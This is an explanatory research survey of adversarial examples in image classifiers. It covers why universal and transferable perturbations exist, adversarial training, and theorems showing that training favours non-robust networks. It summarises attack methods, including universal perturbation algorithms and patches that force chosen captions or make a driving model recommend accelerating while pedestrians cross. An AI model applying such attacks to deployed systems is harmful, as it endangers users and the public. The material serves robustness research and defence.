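# Why adversarial examples generalise across inputs, and what that means for certified robustness

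## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean for them to generalise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. For example, a person still recognises a cat in an altered photograph, but the model classifies it as a truck. Researchers have made such inputs for image, speech, text and video models, and for malware detectors. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to a 1988 paper and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for image classification had the same weakness and coined the term "adversarial examples".

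Much of the research uses images, because an image is already a list of numbers and an attacker can change each one slightly. The example here is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1.

### Classifiers, margins and small changes

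A classifier is a function that takes such a list of numbers and returns one of the classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and returning the class with the highest score. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the true class. The margin is the lead of the true class over its closest rival:

$$m(x,y)=s_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}s_k(x).$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose an image of a cat scores 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for the runner-up, "dog". The margin is 0.7, so any change to the image that shifts the difference between the two scores by more than 0.7 in favour of "dog" changes the answer to "dog".

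An attacker therefore looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of 3,072 small numbers to add to the image, that pushes the margin below zero. "Small" needs a measure, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. On CIFAR-10 the most common limit is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value by up to eight levels.

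These norms allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10. But an attacker with that $\ell_2$ limit can change a single colour value by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit does not allow. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other.

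The threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on deep learning theory, treats the choice of norm and radius as part of the modelling assumption. That choice needs to be justified, because an adversarial example must keep its true class, and it may not if the radius is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier could be robust to that attack. If each value can change by at most 8/255, the picture looks the same to a person. The threat models discussed here also assume that the attacker acts after training. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, and a defence against one may not help with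 the other.

An adversarial perturbation also differs from random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which depends on whether any harmful perturbation exists within the radius, from probabilistic robustness, the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. A model can have very high probabilistic robustness and still fail the adversarial criterion, since a single harmful perturbation within the radius is enough to fail it.

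### Ordinary error and robust error

Let $f$ be a classifier and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of images and labels from which the data come. The ordinary error on a training set of $n$ images, and on the whole distribution, is

$$\widehat{R}_0(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big],\qquad R_0(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust error at radius $\epsilon$ counts an image as a failure if any allowed perturbation makes the answer wrong:

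$$\widehat{R}_\epsilon(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\|\delta\|\le\epsilon:\ f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big],$$

$$R_\epsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exists\,\|\delta\|\le\epsilon:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

The perturbation $\delta=0$ is always available, so robust error is never below ordinary error. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

Nobody can compute the quantities on the right of the two pairs exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Researchers estimate them on a test set, images from the same source that they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two levels:

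$$\mathrm{Gap}_\epsilon(f)=R_\epsilon(f)-\widehat{R}_\epsilon(f).$$

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines the robust generalisation gap by the same subtraction, but with a squared-error loss instead of the count of mistakes. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the ordinary generalisation gap. A classifier that fails on every image in both sets has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone does not show that a classifier is robust.

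Robust error is also harder to measure than ordinary error. Checking whether $f(x)$ is right takes one evaluation of the network, but checking every $x+\delta$ would mean searching a region of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. Their example of a standard network, one trained on unaltered images, classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, which is as low as the bound can go.

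### Three claims that share a word

For that network ordinary accuracy carries over to new images very well, and so does the weakness. But "adversarial examples generalise" can mean any of these:

- Nearly every unseen input has some adversarial example near it. The attacker may need a different perturbation for each input.
- One perturbation works on many unseen inputs. The attacker computes it once, from a sample of images, and adds it to images that played no part in the computation. This is a universal perturbation.
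- An attack made on one model works on another. The attacker computes the perturbation with a model at hand and uses it against a different one. This is transfer.

The robust accuracy of 0% is evidence only that nearly every input has an adversarial example nearby ($\forall x\,\exists\delta$, reading "all" as "nearly all"). It doesn't show that a universal perturbation exists, which would require a single $\delta$ that works on nearly every input ($\exists\delta\,\forall x$). Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "A" below 0.5 and "B" above it, and that half the inputs are at 0.49 and half at 0.51. A change of 0.02 in the right direction changes the answer for any input. But adding 0.02 works only on the inputs at 0.49, and subtracting it works only on those at 0.51, so no single change works on more than half. A perturbation that works on most inputs does, however, show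 that most inputs have an adversarial example within the same radius.

Transfer is another separate matter because it involves a second model. For example, if each input consists of two numbers, either of which is enough to tell the classes apart, one model may rely on the first number and another on the second. Both models may be easy to attack on every input, but changing only the first number doesn't change the second model's answer.

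Real networks are less independent than that, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. According to NIST, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and even networks trained on a different set of images.

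Adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on different data, which is surprising because it is hard to explain if they are accidents of one training run. In that case, the errors in a network's boundary between classes would depend on its random starting weights and its training sample. A network with different weights and training images would have errors in other places, so a perturbation tuned to the first network's boundary should do it little more harm than random noise of the same size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called generalisation across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. They argued that the cause was the largely linear behaviour of networks, whereas earlier attempts at an explanation had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting.

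Transfer between networks trained on different samples is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a single network. But the networks still share the source of their data, their training method and usually much of their design, and transfer alone doesn't show which of these is responsible.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, differing only in the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to push all of them into another chosen class. The perturbation worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimisation. When they applied the perturbation to the numbers inside a hidden layer instead of to the image, it still worked on the network it was made for but mostly failed on the others. They suggest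 that networks trained on similar data learn similar functions from image to class but represent them differently inside, so an attack transfers when it acts on what the networks share. The perturbation size limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0, well above 8/255, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often small perturbations transfer.

Careful researchers keep these claims separate. For instance, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, distinguish perturbations made for one input from universal ones and treat transfer between models separately. The distinction also matters for defence, because a method can work much better against one kind of attack than against another.

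### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that are under attack. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside. On a training set it reads

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the scores are. The inner maximum is the attack. For CIFAR-10 they approximated it in seven steps. Each step computes, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss, moves the value two levels that way, and pulls it back if it has strayed more than eight levels from the original. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with its correct label. It repeats the attack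 at each step of training, because a perturbation that worked on the old weights may be useless against the new ones. All this makes training several times more expensive.

In 2017 the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) later compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of them correctly, and 75.28% under attack. So for about 18% of the test images, the robust model is right on the unaltered image but a known attack can make it wrong.

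The 2017 experiments also show that a network can have adversarial examples for many inputs even when few transfer to it from another network. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. Attacks computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images never cut it below 85.6%, and the most effective attack from an independently trained copy with the same adversarial training cut it to 64.2%. Testing the network only with attacks from an ordinary model would have made it look almost immune, even though more than half of the test images had an adversarial example within the radius.

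Adversarial training lowers the average worst-case loss over the training images, but users need it to be low on average over future images. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which deals with language models, researchers have worked extensively on the inner maximisation, but current methods don't address the gap between these two averages. More and colleagues call it a persistent difficulty that robust error can be low in training but remain high on test data.

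When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for one image, since it is a proof that the model's prediction is the same everywhere within a stated radius of that image. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call this property local robustness. A researcher can prove it for thousands of CIFAR-10 images, but a new photograph will generally lie outside the regions those proofs cover, even though the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples extends to new photographs. This raises the question of whether guarantees also generalise.

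## How can one perturbation fool a network on inputs it was not made for?

Ordinarily, an attacker needs the photograph they want to attack and must search for a perturbation that fools the network on it. A universal perturbation can be applied to new images without repeating that search. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for the best image classifiers of the time and work on tens of thousands of unseen images.

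### The 2016 experiment

The experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the resolution these networks take in, a photograph is a list of about 150,000 numbers, here on the scale from 0 to 255. A vector $v$ counts as universal for a classifier $f$ if it is small and changes the classifier's answer on most images:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\ge 1-\tau.$$

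The probability on the left of the second condition is the fooling rate, and $\tau$ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. The fooling rate is the share of images for which the network's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was correct, so it differs slightly from an error rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the limit $\xi$ at 10 levels for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and at 2,000 for the $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000, spread evenly over all the values of an image, moves each by about five levels.

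Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and builds it up from small corrections, taking the images of a sample one at a time. If the network still gives $x_i+v$ the label it gave $x_i$, the algorithm finds the smallest extra vector that moves $x_i+v$ into another class, and adds it to $v$. If $v$ now exceeds the limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector inside the limit. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping every entry to between $-10$ and $10$ levels. A later correction can undo an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes over the sample, until the fooling rate there reaches a target.

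The sample contained 10,000 training images, an average of ten per class. The fooling rates below come from the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which the algorithm had not used.

| Network | Unseen images, $\ell_2$ limit | Unseen images, $\ell_\infty$ limit | The same $\ell_\infty$ vector on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
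| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The rates on the sample itself were at most 2.4 percentage points higher than on unseen images. A vector with 150,000 adjustable entries could easily have overfitted its 10,000 images, but it apparently fitted something they share with other images. Even a vector for GoogLeNet computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the network's answer on more than 30% of the validation set.

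These rates depend on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. For CaffeNet, a random vector with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000 changed the answer on only 10% of the images, while the universal vector of the same norm changed it on 85%. The last column of the table shows that a direction that works well on one network often works fairly well on another, although the rates drop a lot. They drop least between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design.

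### Newer models

One pattern can also mislead models newer than the networks of 2016 on images it was not made for. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, a 2022 model that writes captions for images. BLIP cuts an image into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Parekh used 20 photographs to choose a few patch positions and optimise their content so that the model would write a caption of the attacker's choosing. Parekh then put the same content in the same positions on 50 photographs from a different collection. With 7 of 577 patches, about 1.2% of the image, the attack produced the chosen caption 94–96% of the time. With fewer patches, the result depends heavily on the word the attacker wants. To make the model mention "dough", three patches succeeded on 24% of the photographs and five on 80%.

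Forcing a particular caption is harder than causing just any change of label, so this is a strong attack. But Parekh set no limit on how much the pixels inside the patches could change, and the patches are visible to people. When the changes had to be spread over the image, the attack had to change 25–35% of the pixels.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, with printed patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. Three models that recommend actions from camera images drove past them. Each pattern stays the same while the view changes, so every frame is a new input. At the crosswalk, for example, the attack succeeds on a frame if the model recommends accelerating or keeping its speed while a pedestrian is crossing. Patterns made for one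 model succeeded on 78.5–89.1% of frames with that model and on 64.7–79.4% when one of the other two drove the car. Frames from one approach to one crosswalk look much alike, so this is weaker evidence about unseen inputs than the ImageNet result. Both experiments show that input-independent attacks persist, but because they use visible patches, they don't give a current figure for perturbations as small as those of 2016.

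### Many small changes in one direction

The oldest explanation starts from a model without any hidden layers. A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Adding a perturbation gives

$$s(x+\delta)=s(x)+w\cdot\delta .$$

The second term does not contain $x$, so in a linear model the perturbation changes the score of every input by the same amount, including inputs nobody has seen yet.

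Goodfellow and colleagues added the observation that this shared shift can be large even if the perturbation is tiny. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the largest shift comes from changing every input value by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then moves by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, or $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ weights of average size $m$. For CIFAR-10, let each of the 3,072 weights have size 0.01 and let $\epsilon$ be 8/255. Then

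$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

Each value on its own contributes only about 0.0003. If the signs are random, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017 .$$

The two perturbations are equally large in both norms, but one has 55 times the effect of the other. The ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so for a photograph with 150,000 values it is almost 390. This is enough to explain why random noise is a poor attack. It also makes training on noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Two similar networks trained on images with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% when attacked.

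In the linear account, a single signed vector can fool a two-class network on only one class, which is at most half of the inputs if the classes are balanced. Adding $\delta$ raises every score by 0.96, so inputs of class B with scores between −0.96 and 0 now come out as A, but every input of class A moves further into its own class. The earlier example with inputs at 0.49 and 0.51 has the same limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range along the signs of the weights, the error rose to 99%, but they had to add the pattern to one digit and subtract it from the other.

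With 1,000 classes, the restriction nearly disappears. A vector that raises one class's score more than any other can move every input into that class, except the few that already belong there. Something like this seems to happen in deep networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet assigned perturbed images from many classes to a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm did not target any particular label. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. Whether the vectors also contain real features of these classes is a separate question.

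A deep network is not linear, so the shift depends on the image. One can still write it exactly, by adding up the effect of the perturbation along the way:

$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla s(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

The gradient $\nabla s$ measures how fast the score changes with each input value. In a linear model it equals $w$ everywhere. For a universal perturbation $\delta$ to work this way in a deep network, the gradient near an image has to stay roughly aligned with $\delta$ over the whole step, and the gradients of different images have to point in similar directions.

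Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Their attack used only the signs of the gradient at the starting point, and it worked on a wide variety of models. From this they concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it leads to, so perturbations should carry over from one image to another.

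*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption. Most image networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Such a network is exactly linear on each of many small regions, with a slope that changes from region to region. The paper counted the regions along straight lines from an image. Lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed many regions, and clearly more than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. The result does show that the network is not a single linear function between an image and its adversarial version, but counting regions does not measure how much the slope changes at each crossing. The change may be small, and the integral only requires the slope to stay aligned with $\delta$ on average.

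### Do the boundaries near different images face the same way?

Universality depends on the second condition, agreement between images, which the 2016 experiment also measured. The smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes the answer on image $x$ meets the boundary between the classes at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near $x$. In a two-class linear model, all these directions lie on one line. If they were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that noise would need a norm of about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, compared with about 2,000 for their universal vector and about 50 for a perturbation made for one particular image.

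They collected these directions from the validation images, scaled each to length 1, and computed how many dimensions it takes to describe them. For CaffeNet, most of the directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. To test whether that subspace matters, they drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from its 100 leading dimensions and added it to images not used to find the subspace. This changed the network's answer on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for noise from the whole space. The small subspace also explains how a few hundred images can be enough to find a universal perturbation, since they are only needed to identify that subspace.

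A random vector from the right subspace is still a long way from 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how far shared directions can go if the boundary near each image is flat. Measure lengths so that every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and suppose that all the directions lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. A random vector of length $\rho$ in that subspace has a component of roughly $\rho/\sqrt m$ along any one of them. To cross most of the boundaries, it is enough for that component to be about 1. Their theorem makes this precise. There is a vector of length at most

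$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\tau}$$

that works on a share of at least $1-\tau$ of the images. For a linear model with ten classes $m$ is 9, because each boundary direction is the difference between two classes' weight vectors. For half of the images ($\tau=0.5$) the formula gives a length of about 10. If the directions filled all 3,072 dimensions, it would give about 183.

This theorem doesn't fully account for deep networks, for two reasons. The subspace usually has many more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. The theorem also guarantees only that either $v$ or $-v$ changes the answer on each image, as in the two-class linear case, whereas the 2016 attack added the same vector, with the same sign, to every image.

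### Curved boundaries

Curvature removes the problem with the sign, because a boundary that bends around an image can be crossed by moving either way along the same direction. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and $v$ is a direction at right angles to the shortest way out. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane containing these two directions, moving along $v$ runs parallel to it and never crosses it. If the boundary instead curves around the image, so that the region of the image's class in this plane is a disc of radius $R$, a step along either $v$ or $-v$ leaves the disc after a distance of $\sqrt{2R-1}$. For $R=25$, this distance is 7.

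A boundary that bends around an image in this way is positively curved. It can't bend around both classes at the same spot, but it can bend around images of one class here and images of another class somewhere else. If it does so along the same direction $v$ for most images, then one signed vector can fool the network on both classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem of this form in 2017. It assumes an $m$-dimensional subspace in which, for nearly every image, all but a share $\beta$ of the directions have a curvature of at least $\kappa$. Then some vector of length at most

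$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\tau)}{m}}\;\frac1\kappa+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}$$

changes the answer on a share of at least $1-\tau-\beta$ of the images. The second term grows like the exit distance from the disc, with the square root of the radius of the bend. The theorem also says where to look for such vectors, because its proof draws them at random from the subspace.

They tried this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the directions with the largest average curvature from 100 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions, at one fifth of the norm that random noise would need, changed the network's answer on nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to match that rate. Vectors from the subspace of boundary directions, which ignores curvature, did not reach such rates. They also drew cross-sections of the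 boundary for LeNet and for CaffeNet on ImageNet. The boundary bent strongly around the images along universal perturbations found by the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm does not use curvature, but was almost flat along random directions.

The linear account and the 2017 analysis, which attributes the weakness to curvature rather than flatness, are less opposed than the analysis suggests. Linearity explains why a tiny step can change a single image's score so much, while curvature explains how the same signed step can work on images of different classes. A ReLU network can bend its boundary only where one linear region meets the next, so the directions in which the boundary bends most should cross the most regions.

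The curved subspace also explains why training a network on universal perturbations fails to remove the vulnerability. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them at random to half of the training images, and trained the network for five more rounds. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. It changed the answer on 76.2% of the unseen images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure gave 80.0%, and further repetitions did not bring the rate below 76.2%. For GoogLeNet they had found that different orderings of the sample lead to universal perturbations that are almost at right angles to each other. If a subspace contains such vectors, training against ten of them leaves many others.

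### Bounds from margin and alignment

The curvature theorem depends on the closest boundary point of every image, which is hard to check for a real network. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) derives bounds from quantities that can be estimated by running the network on held-out data. The paper considers two classes and an attacker whose perturbation must lie in a chosen subspace $V$ and have $\ell_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon$. Universal perturbations are roughly the case where $V$ is one-dimensional.

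Two quantities decide the outcome. One is the score divided by the length of its gradient,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|},$$

which estimates the distance from $x$ to the boundary as if the network were linear. They call it the margin, although it is a distance and not a lead in score. The other is the alignment $a$, the length of the part of the gradient's direction that lies inside $V$. It is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in $V$, and 0 if it is at right angles to $V$, in which case the attacker can't get anywhere at first.

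For a linear classifier the fooling rate is easy to write down. Of a budget $\varepsilon$ only the part $a\varepsilon$ points towards the boundary, so the attack succeeds on exactly those inputs with $\rho(x)\le a\varepsilon$. For networks whose gradient changes gradually, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that

$$\text{fooling rate}\;\ge\;\Pr\!\big[\rho(x)\le \tfrac12 a\varepsilon\big]-\tau-\gamma .$$

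Here $\tau$ is the share of inputs whose alignment is below $a$, and $\gamma$ is the share whose gradient is too short to be useful. If $V$ is random, the rate is an average over the choice of $V$. The factor of one half allows for the network's curvature. The bound holds only up to a maximum budget, which is smaller when the gradient changes faster.

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, with any given gradient, so by the formula an attacker who uses one needs about 55 times the budget of someone who follows the gradient. The attacker does better with the direction that the gradients of different inputs have most in common. Suppose that this direction accounts for 60% of the gradients' squared length on average. Then at least 47% of the inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more, and a budget of four times the usual margin guarantees success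 on most of them, as long as it stays within the range of the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues tried this on LeNet, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. They computed gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients shared one direction far more strongly than any other. When they used it as a perturbation on separate test images, the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget and stayed above the theorem's bound.

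But the attacker in this theorem has more freedom than the one in 2016. The fooling rate is defined so that an attack succeeds on an input if any vector in $V$ within the budget works, so even when $V$ is one-dimensional, the attacker can choose the sign and size separately for each input. The bound therefore applies to a universal direction, and the fooling rate of one fixed vector can be lower.

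Another of their theorems yields a fixed vector, assuming that the inputs of one class fill a bounded region evenly. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, shifting every point by the same vector of length $\varepsilon$ moves at least a fraction $1-e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/8}$ of them outside the ball, whatever the vector's direction. For $d=3072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 98%. Real images are clearly not spread out like this. ImageNet photographs have an average norm of about 50,000. If they filled a ball of that radius, a random vector of norm 2,000 would change nearly every answer, but in 2016 such a vector changed only 10%. The theorem shows that universal perturbations can exist without any shared structure in the network, but the ones found in practice must have a different origin.

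### Training can prefer the fragile network

The accounts so far describe the shape of the trained network but do not explain why training produces that shape, when a more robust network might classify the data equally well. For two-layer networks, there are proofs that training can produce a less robust network even when a more robust one would classify the data equally well.

The networks in question compute

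$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

and answer with the sign of $N(x)$, so the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard loss. Many settings of the weights classify the training data perfectly, and gradient flow favours some of them over others without anybody having asked for it. Theorists call this its implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, had shown what it favours here. Once the loss is small enough, the weights converge in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

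$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

Training tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear model, this also puts the decision boundary as far from the examples as possible. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows with a small example that this need not be true in a network with a hidden layer.

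Take $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions, where point $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half of them have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. Give the network one unit per point, with output weight $v_j=y_j$. There are two ways to set the rest:

- With $w_j=2x_j/d$ and $b_j=-1$, each unit is active only near its own point. Every point gets a score of $+1$ or $-1$, as it should. A change smaller than $\sqrt d/2$ cannot switch on any other unit and leaves the answer alone.
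- With $w_j=x_j/d$ and $b_j=0$, every point gets the same score as before and the weights are smaller. But each point now sits exactly at the threshold of all the other units. A small step towards all the points of the opposite class at once switches on $d/2$ units, each of which contributes a little to the wrong answer.

In the second network, a perturbation of norm $2\sqrt2$, about 2.8, turns a score of $+1$ into $-1$, however large $d$ is. In 3,072 dimensions, the first network withstands any perturbation of norm below 27.7. A preference for small weights favours the second network. As in the linear account, many tiny contributions add up because they all have the same sign.

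The general theorem covers training points of norm $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network then exists for which every change of answer on a training point takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, about as large as the point itself. They also prove that gradient flow ends up at a network with a much smaller adversarial perturbation,

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right),$$

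for $m$ training points, as long as both labels make up a constant share of them. The number of points must not exceed $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest inner product between two of them. With random points that allows roughly $\sqrt d$ of them, and $z$ then has a norm of roughly $d^{1/4}$. The width of the network and its starting weights play no role.

The perturbation $z$ is the same for all inputs up to its sign. The theorem subtracts $z$ from points labelled $+1$ and adds it to points labelled $-1$. Vardi and colleagues compare $z$ to the universal perturbations of 2016, but the theorem's guarantee covers only one class if an attacker adds the same vector to every input. In the small example, a better proof could not remove this restriction. Any vector shorter than $\sqrt d$ shifts the scores of all points up or down by nearly the same amount, and a short calculation shows that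 it can't flip the predicted labels of points from both classes.

The theorem also covers only training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new inputs. Their data come in $k$ clusters, each with a fixed label. The cluster centres have norm $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another, and the points around each centre have a Gaussian spread of at most 1 in each dimension. The extended theorem requires at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, which in 3,072 dimensions is about 64 times the number of clusters. With high probability, every network that gradient flow can converge to then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But the perturbation $z=\eta\sum_j y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)}$, with a sign that again depends on the class, changes the answer for nearly all new inputs. Here $\mu^{(j)}$ is the centre of cluster $j$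 and $y^{(j)}$ is its label. The norm of $z$ is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, whereas a network with one unit per cluster would classify equally well and withstand perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$.

This $z$ is built only from the cluster centres and their labels. Only its sign depends on the input, and it doesn't depend on which examples were in the training set. Two networks trained on different samples from the same clusters therefore share it, which can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training data. Frei and colleagues explain the weakness by comparison with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier works well, but its output changes with movement towards any of the $k$ centres, and the effects of small movements towards all of them add up. Near each input, the robust network is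 sensitive to only one centre. Gradient flow produces a network that is nonlinear but, like the linear classifier, sensitive in all $k$ directions.

The data don't make this unavoidable. If the clusters are tight, a rule that gives each new input the label of its nearest training example is equally accurate, and it takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to change its answer.

The theorem's conditions are strict at realistic sizes. With a spread of 1, its inequality requires about 1.4 million dimensions to allow even two clusters, so it rules them out in 3,072 dimensions. With a spread of $1/\sqrt d$ and centres exactly at right angles, 3,072 dimensions allow nine clusters. The effect seems to occur under weaker conditions than the proofs require. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. They used as many as $d^{1.5}$ points, or about 31,600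 at the largest size, whereas their theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest score. Moving those points along a single direction, with the sign set by the class, changed the network's answer on all of them at a norm far below $\sqrt d$. Networks with 100 units and with 8,000 units were about equally easy to fool.

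## Do adversarial perturbations contain real features of the data?

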